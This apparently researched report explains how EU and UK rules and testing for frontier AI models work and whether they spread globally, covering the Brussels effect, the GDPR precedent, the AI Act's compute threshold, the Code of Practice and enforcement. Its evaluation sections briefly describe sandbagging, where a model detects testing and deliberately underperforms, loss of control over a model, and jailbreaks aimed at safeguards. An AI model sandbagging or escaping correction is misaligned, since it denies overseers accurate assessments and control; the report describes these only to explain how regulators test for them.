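# EU and UK rules and testing for frontier AI models, and their influence on global standards

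## What does it mean for one government's AI rules to become the world's?

The European Union and the United Kingdom both try to limit the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence models. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts legal duties on companies that offer such models in Europe. The UK has no comparable law, but its government runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models by agreement with the companies that build them. Crum (2025) recounts in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that when the EU's member governments approved the AI Act, they declared that it could set a global standard. But most of the companies concerned are American, so the reach of either approach depends heavily on decisions made outside Europe.

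### Frontier models and how evaluators test them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The company that builds it, called the developer, first trains it on very large amounts of text, images and computer code, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The developer then offers the model to the public or to other companies that build products on it. Legal definitions vary by country. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for models that can perform many different tasks, and has a top category for those "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this category if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would need almost four months to perform that many. Computation is only a rough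 measure of capability, but a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The evaluators choose tasks and a scoring rule, run the model on each task, often several times because its answers vary, and compare the score with that of human experts or an earlier model. To measure skill at hacking, they might connect the model to a practice network and count how many steps of a break-in it completes. To test safeguards, they try to get the model to give help it should refuse. Failure at a task is harder to interpret than success, because the model may only have lacked better tools, more time or a cleverer prompt. Evaluators therefore often want access that customers do not get, such as a version with the safeguards switched off, and for an unreleased model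 only the developer can provide it.

Governments want these tests before release because some of the harm is hard to undo afterwards. Other companies quickly build products on a new model. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and the developer cannot retrieve the copies. The main argument for independent evaluation is that the developer knows far more about the model than the authorities do and has a commercial interest in launching it. Pre-deployment testing leaves time to repair a safeguard or postpone a launch, but it cannot cover uses that nobody has thought of yet or problems that arise while the developer's staff use the model internally.

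### Three things that people call a standard

"Global standard" can mean a legal duty, a technical standard or a test practice. A legal duty binds a company whether it agrees or not, and a regulator can punish a breach. A technical standard is a document in which a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out an agreed way of doing something. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires it. A test practice is a way of testing that others adopt, such as a set of tasks, a piece of software or a format for reporting results.

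In the hacking example, a law might require developers to assess whether their models could help with cyberattacks, and a technical standard might specify how to plan and document the assessment. Evaluators would still have to choose a practice network for the test. If most of them chose the same one, they would share a test practice that no legislature or standards body had required.

The categories feed into one another. In the EU, standards bodies write "harmonised standards" at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, so the engineers who draft it partly decide what the law requires. Greenleaf notes in *EU AI Act* that national standards often follow international ones. An EU policy written into an ISO standard can therefore reach countries that never copied the EU's law.

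### The Brussels effect

The best-known account of how one jurisdiction's rules spread comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argued that the EU exports its rules through the market, without international institutions or the cooperation of other countries. A foreign company that wants to sell in Europe changes its product to meet European rules, then finds it cheaper to sell the changed product everywhere than to keep two versions.

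*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out five conditions for one jurisdiction's rules to spread worldwide. One is market size, though the market's share of a company's sales matters more than its absolute size. An EU directive on scrapped cars had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese carmakers, who sold many there, adapted. Another condition is regulatory capacity, which means having expert institutions that can punish a company, if necessary by shutting it out of the market. The jurisdiction must also prefer strict rules, since a company that meets the strictest rule will usually satisfy laxer ones too. And the targets of the rules must be unable to leave easily. Consumers stay in Europe however strict its toy rules become, but capital can move, so a European tax on financial transactions could drive trading to other cities.

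Those four conditions only allow the EU to govern what foreign companies do in Europe. For a rule to spread beyond Europe, the company's conduct must also be non-divisible, meaning the company cannot, or would rather not, follow one rule in Europe and another elsewhere. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) distinguishes legal, technical and economic reasons for this. The reason is legal in a merger, because two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. It is technical when engineers may find it hard to split a service by region, and economic when the company could split it but would lose the savings of making one product at large scale.

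Some duties on frontier models are easier to confine to one market than others. A developer normally trains a model once, at great expense, and sells it in many countries. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, examined the draft AI Act and pointed to the cost of "early forking", where a rule affects such a basic feature that the developer must split the product early and maintain two sets of technology in parallel. By contrast, a report to a European office costs little to confine to Europe. A developer could well run one set of safety tests for the whole world and send the reports only to the EU.

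Bradford distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies apply a rule in markets where no law requires it, from a de jure effect, in which other governments write a similar rule into their own law. The first can lead to the second, because exporters that have already paid to comply often lobby their own governments for the same rule so that domestic rivals bear the cost too. Siegmann and Anderljung add three more channels for the de jure effect: governments may copy EU law because they expect it to be good, the EU may promote its model in international negotiations, and it may attach conditions to trade.

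Both the AI Act and EU data protection law apply to some companies outside the EU, which Greenleaf distinguishes from voluntary adoption. An American developer that follows the AI Act for its European customers is obeying a law that binds it. The de facto effect starts when the developer also follows the Act's rules for customers outside the EU, such as those in the United States or Japan.

### The precedent of data protection

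In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel both called for a "GDPR for AI". The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gives people in the EU rights over the data companies hold about them and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. People who hope the AI Act will shape rules worldwide usually cite the GDPR as a precedent, but it is a less clear-cut one than its reputation suggests.

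Some companies extended the GDPR's protections to users outside Europe. Four days before the law took effect, Microsoft (2018) promised its consumer customers worldwide the core rights to know what data the company collects about them, correct it, delete it and take it elsewhere. In September 2018 Microsoft reported that about two million Americans had used its privacy dashboard, more than in any other country. Facebook offered the same settings everywhere but did not promise European-style rights, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft pledges to extend EU data rights worldwide* (2018). It also moved 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with the American company, according to a Reuters report in The Irish Times, *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR*. Those users were to get the same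 privacy controls as Europeans, but they could no longer complain to the Irish data protection regulator or sue in Irish courts. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, made a similar change in the same month as Microsoft's pledge.

Evidence from larger samples is mixed. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, compared 177 firms' privacy policies for American and European users and found that 75% used the same policy for both. In *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview about the work, they said that a physical presence in the EU was the strongest predictor of whether a firm extended EU protections to American users. Firms were also more willing to extend cheap protections than expensive ones.

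Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, tracked the policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019 and reached a more sceptical conclusion. Many American services rewrote their policies around the time of the GDPR, but only a small minority adopted compliant terms worldwide. Most services that brought their policies into line with it limited at least some of the new protections to Europeans.

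The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a single text can apply worldwide and still reserve certain rights for EU residents. Davis himself also stressed that many American policies fall short of the GDPR. Frankenreiter's finding is still a problem for the theory, because if online services could distinguish Europeans from Americans so easily, data protection was more divisible than its status as the model case implies.

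The effect on legislation is easier to see, and the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) tracks it country by country. Sri Lanka modelled its 2022 act directly on the GDPR. Kenya and Thailand followed it explicitly in many respects, and California passed a privacy act in 2018, soon after the GDPR took effect. Discussions of Brazil's 2018 law cited the GDPR as a model, though the law differs on fines and breach reporting. Indonesia passed a similar law in 2022 but still had no supervisory body to enforce it in mid-2025.

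Governments also had a material reason to follow the EU. It lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose data protection it judges equivalent to its own, a status known as "adequacy". Brazil and the EU granted each other this status in January 2026 (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*).

### Influence through expertise

A body without legal backing can still influence others if its tests are good or it has access to models that others lack. The closest theory is "experimentalist governance", which Crum takes from the scholars Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin and contrasts with Bradford's theory. In this theory, several independent jurisdictions face the same problem, and none knows which instruments work best. They watch one another's results and copy selectively, and the EU may copy as much from others as they copy from it. Crum thinks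 this fits AI better because the dangers of AI are far less certain than the privacy harms addressed by the GDPR, which could build on settled law. He places the two theories on one spectrum, and Bradford also counts the EU's experience and technical assistance among the reasons governments copy its rules.

Governments can readily use each other's AI testing. To find out whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, a government needs specialists, suitable tasks and access to the model before release. If one institute has all of these, others can reuse its tasks and software or rely on its findings, whether or not they trade with its country. This arrangement is vulnerable because a developer that grants access by agreement can withdraw it. An institute that can no longer test new models has less to offer, although its published methods remain available.

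The UK fits this route because it lacks what Bradford's mechanism needs. It has no frontier AI law, so companies have no strict British rule to carry into other markets and face no penalty for ignoring one, and its market is much smaller than the EU's. The UK can instead offer AISI's skill and its access to models. The EU has a large consumer market, a binding law and a supervisor for these models, the Commission's AI Office, so the market route is open to it, at least on paper. The two routes overlap, though. The AI Office needs its own technical expertise to judge what developers submit, and some developers may cooperate with AISI partly to stay on good terms with a government that could still legislate.

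### How to recognise influence

Similarity between a European rule and what a company or government does elsewhere is weak evidence that the rule influenced them. A convincing case would show that the practice changed, that the timing fits, and that nothing else explains the change better.

One government's rules should count as the world's only if they change how companies act in other countries. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said in an interview that Facebook would apply the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, globally "in spirit". That same month, the company confirmed that it was changing its contracts with most of its users so that the law would not cover them. Those contracts are better evidence of the law's global influence than what Zuckerberg said.

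Timing can mislead about whether one government's rules caused a change elsewhere. The EU enacted the GDPR in 2016 and companies spent two years preparing for it, so a change may come before a rule takes effect and still result from it. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* traces such laws back to Sweden in 1973, and MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* reports that 132 countries had them by 2019. The GDPR cannot have prompted most of those countries to pass their first data privacy laws, though some, such as Japan and Switzerland, later revised their laws in response to it. Since 2020, an average of 5.4 more countries a year have adopted such laws, compared with 3.3 over the whole period. EU influence could explain the increase, but so could the general spread of digital business. Greenleaf told MLex that the GDPR is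 generally the most important single influence on new and revised laws, but that countries vary greatly in which parts they copy.

The hardest part of showing that EU or UK rules influenced others is ruling out other explanations. Microsoft had called for a national privacy law in the United States since 2005, so its offer to extend EU privacy rights to customers worldwide may reflect its own policy as much as European pressure. Frankenreiter suggests that other companies wanted good publicity or a reputation for privacy. Frontier developers have further motives: their engineers want to know what a model can do, large customers ask about safety, and American states can pass their own laws. A statute that reuses the EU's wording, or a developer that replaces its own test with one AISI designed, would be stronger evidence of influence than similarities alone. If a developer already ran the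 same tests before the EU or the UK had proposed anything, its practice may have shaped the European rule instead.

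## What does the EU require of developers of the most capable models?

The AI Act gives developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk four duties beyond those that apply to all general-purpose models. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks it could pose at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, sets out these duties in a few lines and leaves largely open how developers should meet them.

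Two documents published in July 2025 supply most of the detail. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who must comply and from when, and the Code of Practice describes one way to comply. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For models already on the EU market by then, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

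### Who has to comply

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The threshold for systemic risk is 100 times higher. The test for general-purpose models is only indicative, so a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech falls outside the law's definition.

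Developers of all general-purpose models must write technical documentation, explain the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Annex XI to the Act lists what the documentation must cover, such as the model's architecture and training data. For models with systemic risk, the list also includes the developer's evaluations and adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers that release a model free of charge under an open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

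The duties apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A company in California that sells access to its model in Germany has the same duties as a company in Paris, and must also appoint a representative in the EU before it starts selling. "Placing on the market" means supplying the model for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. A developer can do this by offering a download, a chatbot website, a phone app or an application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Copying the model onto a European customer's own servers also counts.

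The rules can apply to a developer that has never dealt with a European customer. Suppose an American developer sells its model only in the United States, and an American software company builds it into a product that it then sells in Europe. The European Commission considers that the developer has placed the model on the EU market, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use there. If the developer has ruled it out, the software company becomes the model's "provider", the Act's term for the party that must meet its duties. A developer can therefore avoid these duties by excluding European use in its contracts, but it then gives up European sales.

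A company that modifies someone else's model can also become its provider. The Commission's indicative threshold is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large.

Internal use is less straightforward. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the duties do not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines therefore count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to such a product or service, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Spain would probably be covered, while one that used it only for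 laboratory experiments would not. The answer is less clear if a developer uses an unreleased model to write much of the code for the chatbot it sells. The developer could argue that the model was not essential because its engineers might have written the code themselves.

A developer that intends to sell a model in Europe has duties well before release. The European Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main training run and expects developers to manage risks from then on. But the Code of Practice requires the full risk assessment only before the model goes on the market. Until then, a developer can rely on lighter checks at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training, unless the results show that more is needed. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before it had to complete the full assessment.

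### The compute threshold and two worked cases

For a common type of language model, the European Commission gives a rule of thumb for estimating whether a planned model will cross the line of 10^25 operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token during training. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the model's prediction, and about four more are then used to work out how to adjust the parameter.

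A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have a training compute of 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. According to *Art. 52 AI Act*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the article, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to make the estimate before the main training run starts, since companies plan their computing needs in advance.

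Some models contain many specialised sections and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters used to process a given token are called "active". For a model with 50 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, the calculation gives 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24, which is a tenth below the threshold. The Commission states its rule of thumb for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and gives no separate formula for models that use only some. But its more general method counts the operations actually performed in training, which suggests that only active parameters should be counted.

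Even so, the second developer could not be sure of staying below the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The developer must also count other computation that improved the model, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training material written by an AI model). Suppose it had used a model of the same size to write 10 trillion tokens of this data. At about two operations per active parameter per token, that adds 10^24 operations and brings the total to exactly 10^25, so any fine-tuning would push it over the threshold. All 10 trillion tokens count, even if the developer discarded most of them as too poor to use.

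The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability. A model just below the threshold could be as capable as a larger one if its developer had better data or more efficient training methods. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, without having to count the computation used to train the large model. The threshold also excludes computation after training, even though models often give better answers when they spend longer on a question.

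The proxy can also cover too many models. The legal basis for the category is "high-impact capabilities", which a model has if it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission expects that level to rise over time, but the threshold does not automatically rise with it. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which follows the Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still puts the threshold at 10^25, though the Commission can change the figure through secondary legislation.

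In the meantime, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it is no longer among the most advanced. The developer must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage risk, not as proof that there is none.

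The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. *Annex XIII*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of business and other users. The hypothetical model at 9 × 10^24 could therefore be designated if it performed as well as the leading models. The duties would start only when the Commission informed the developer, by which time the model might have been on sale for months. After six months the developer can ask for a review if it gives new reasons. A developer that fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold has these duties from the moment the model crossed it, and may also be fined.

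### The Code of Practice

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission says the third matters only to the small number of companies whose models pose systemic risk. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the independent experts who led its drafting describe it as a voluntary tool that specifies one way to comply with part of the Act. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused. Signing does not prove compliance, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, at least until there are harmonised standards to follow.

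CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter has ten commitments, most of which cover a model from early planning to its use by customers.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) begins with a Safety and Security Framework, the developer's standing plan for managing risk. The developer explains in the framework when it will run its lighter checks, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable and what protections it will add as its models become more capable. It must also estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest risk level its models have reached so far, and say whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions.

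The developer must approve this Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. It must also review the Framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework no longer works or that staff are not following it.

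Next the developer identifies the risks that a particular model could pose. It has to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which of them are systemic for this model. Whatever it concludes, it must always examine four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could help someone cause an attack or accident with such weapons or materials, for instance by making them easier for a person without training to develop.
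- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to direct, correct or shut down the model reliably.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

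For each risk, the developer writes scenarios that describe how the harm might come about. It then analyses the risk using its own tests of the model and information from outside the model, such as incident records and expert interviews, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Samwald and colleagues accept estimates in a range of formats, from a probability distribution to a single word such as "moderate".

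### How developers must test their models

Appendix 3 of the chapter contains the evaluation rules and is the most technically demanding part of the Code. Tests must be sound in their own terms. Samwald and colleagues suggest, among other things, using large enough samples, repeating the tests under different conditions and making sure that the model did not see the questions during training. The results must also be informative about behaviour outside the test. For example, the developer might record how its practice network differs from a real company's. Other researchers should be able to get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

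The rules on "elicitation", which means bringing out everything a model can do, are meant to make it more informative when a model fails a test. Evaluators must at least match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the developer's scenarios. If a scenario involves a criminal group that would retrain the model and connect it to hacking software, the evaluators have to do something comparable. They must also give the model the tools it is likely to have in ordinary use and reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately performs below its ability.

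A developer that relies on safeguards to keep a risk acceptable must test those safeguards too. Evaluators try to get around them, for instance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make the model ignore its training. The more the decision to release the model depends on the safeguards, the more thorough these tests must be.

Under the Code, evaluation teams also need both technical skill and knowledge of the danger they are testing for, so a test of biological risks should involve people who understand biology. Possible signs of sufficient expertise include a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, three years' work in the field, or having designed an evaluation method that others have reviewed or widely use. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Teams must also have enough computing power to run and repeat long tests, and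 enough engineering help to find software faults that could make the model look weaker than it is.

Where appropriate, evaluators must be able to use the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also be able to see its written reasoning and some of its internal workings, such as the raw scores used to choose each word. Developers may add security measures to prevent leaks.

Both the developer's own staff and external evaluators must test the model. The external evaluators need relevant expertise, secure working practices and the same standard of access, information and time as the staff. They cannot depend on the developer financially or in any other way, and must draw their conclusions free of its control. That definition does not exclude a government body such as AISI, so one set of tests could in principle serve both the British government and a developer's obligations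 under the Code.

A developer can do without external evaluators in two situations. The first is when it cannot find qualified ones. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This could become a significant loophole if qualified evaluators stay scarce. The European Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that the field was still developing and that evaluators' methods might be inconsistent at first, and said it would allow for this in its enforcement.

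The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment. The developer must also know the earlier model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk. It must not raise any materially different risk scenario or have any known feature that makes it materially more dangerous. A model that advances the state of the art should fail this test, so the exemption mainly helps developers that release smaller or cheaper versions. But an earlier model released before July 2025 may never have gone through the kind of assessment the Code now requires.

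Independent testing continues after release. Unless the exemption for similarly safe models applies, the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter requires developers to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not train the model on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. They can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days.

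### The decision to release

After analysing the risks, the developer decides whether they are acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, its Framework must set measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For cyber offence, a developer might define a lower tier as finding known flaws in software and a higher one as breaking into a defended company network without human help. The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case tests are weak, safeguards fail or the model later improves.

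If a risk is unacceptable, a signatory cannot go ahead as planned. It must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment. Samwald and colleagues apply this to developing and using a model as well as releasing it.

Developers can largely choose their own safety measures. They could remove dangerous material from the training data, filter the model's answers, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access only to customers they have checked. The measures they choose must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

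The security measures, which protect the model itself from theft or unauthorised release, are more specific. The developer sets a "security goal" that defines which attackers it must be able to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outside groups with roughly the resources of ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. The required measures include a register of every device that stores the model's parameters, strong encryption, and background checks on staff with access to unreleased models. Developers may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. They do not have to protect a model in this way if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

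Duties to protect model weights are difficult to confine to Europe. A thief who copied the weights from a data centre in Texas could use them anywhere, so a developer has to protect its copies outside Europe too.

### Reporting to the AI Office

The developer explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. In it, the developer describes the model, sets out the evaluations and their results, and justifies its conclusion that the risks are acceptable. It must also state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For each relevant evaluation, the developer includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can check its interpretation of the scores. It also includes reports by external evaluators, where confidentiality allows. If there were none, it must explain why.

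This report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days later if it first sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office does not have to approve a model before Europeans can use it.

The developer must update the report if something seriously undermines its reasoning, such as an incident or a large gain in capability. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. The public may see much less, because the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers to publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

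The developer must also assign responsibility for risk within the company. Among other things, it is supposed to give staff the resources they need and not retaliate against employees who report dangers to the authorities.

Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. The developer must report an incident even if it has only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

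| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Developers have more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, probably because an attack can spread while officials wait for the report, and a stolen model can do further damage. The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed, the model's part in it and what the developer intends to do. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report, including an analysis of the cause, is due within 60 days of the resolution. These rules apply throughout a model's life, so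 a developer would also have to report the theft of an unreleased model's weights.

### What the developer still decides

The Code requires the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable, but sets no figure or fixed limit. The developer also defines its own risk tiers, writes the scenarios, chooses most of the tests and selects the external evaluators. The developer is also the first to judge whether a model is similar enough to an earlier one to qualify for an exemption.

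Two developers could therefore follow the same steps and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. Suppose both find that their models can give a biology student substantial help with one difficult step in making a pathogen. One developer has put that ability in a tier that rules out release, while the other considers it acceptable as long as the model refuses most such requests. Both could produce a Framework, test thoroughly and send the AI Office a well-argued report.

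Critics can fairly call such duties procedural, since they govern how a company reaches a decision much more than what it may decide. The regulated companies also partly set the standard by which officials will judge them, because in the Code, Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as the methods that developers of such models accept as best. If these developers all tested for too little, best practice would be too weak. The Code often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, but the leading developers employ many of the people who know what that is.

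The usual reply is that fixed tests would soon be obsolete. A hacking exercise that no model could complete when the law passed might be easy for every new model two years later, so it would no longer distinguish dangerous models from the rest. EU legislation takes years to change, while developers release new models every few months. Once a test is public, its questions and answers can also end up in training data. Samwald and colleagues similarly describe the search for effective safety methods as an evolving challenge in the Code's recitals, and ask readers to interpret the commitments in light of their purpose. They also want developers to be free to use better methods when they find them.

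That is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but it does not explain why the developer should set the level of acceptable risk. A legislature could set the limit and leave the method of measurement open. Aviation regulators do roughly this when they set a maximum probability for catastrophic failures and let manufacturers show that a design meets it. But they have decades of data on parts that fail in known ways. Nobody has comparable data on how often an AI model will help someone build a weapon, and a precise legal limit would be of little use if developers could not tell whether they met it.

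The EU has a middle option between setting a numerical limit and relying on the developer's own judgement. It could list specific abilities, bar developers from releasing models that have them without certain safeguards, and update the list as models change. The Code already does something similar for security by describing the attackers that a developer must be able to stop. It also requires every signatory to examine the same four risks and explain in writing why it accepts them. A developer with very lax criteria would have to defend them to the AI Office, which can question whether they are "appropriate" under the Code. How much that constrains developers depends on whether the AI Office has the expertise to find the weak points in a report and the will to act on them.

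## Can and will the EU enforce these requirements?

The European Commission could not punish developers for ignoring the duties on general-purpose models during the first year those duties applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. By early December it had publicly used only the power to demand information.

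### From questions to fines

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on the Act's help site, describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as a first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not sufficient. The Act allows but does not require a dialogue before each formal step.

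The European Commission's first formal power is to request information under Article 91 of the AI Act. Without having to suspect a breach, it may ask for the documentation a developer must keep, or for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The Scientific Panel of independent experts can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own work. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

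If a provider's answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model. *Article 92* of the AI Act also lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after the Scientific Panel has issued a formal alert. In that case, officials could test the model without sending questions first. Either way, they must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

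The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules for these evaluations. The Commission may ask for the source code, the model's weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did, because a developer that could see the tests might train its next model to pass them. The rules came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the powers did.

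Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can "request" corrective measures, and a developer that ignores a request risks a fine. The Commission can tell a developer to meet its documentation and copyright duties, or to appoint an EU representative, without first evaluating the model. To require measures against a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The duties specific to frontier models are therefore slower to enforce than those that apply to every general-purpose model.

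The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 93 requires only that this step be necessary and appropriate. A developer may instead offer commitments during a dialogue with the Commission, which can then make them binding and close the matter.

The procedural rules allow the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens any proceedings for a fine. It may do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the law. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention such orders, so a developer might well argue in court that the Commission cannot create this power through a procedural regulation.

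The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Lawfare also notes that the maximum percentage is higher under some other EU laws, at 4% under the GDPR and 6% under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

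The Commission can fine a developer without first trying everything else. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a corrective measure. Article 101 applies the 3% ceiling to all four, although Lawfare gives a lower ceiling of 1% for withholding information or access. In each case, the developer must have acted intentionally or negligently.

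A developer also has procedural rights. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and the developer can ask to see the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase any fine. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice, which gives developers another reason to sign it.

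### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes two sets. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent external evaluation and monitoring models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in the AI Office's informal talks. The Office asked them for those summaries and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law.

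The more credible date for the requests is 24 August, given by Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents developers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, citing a Commission spokesman.

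Accounts also differ on whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. But Article 91, which covers requests about models, does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones. It requires the developer to supply what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. If the Commission sent the requests under Article 91, as Mondaq and Mätzler both indicate, they were binding whatever their title.

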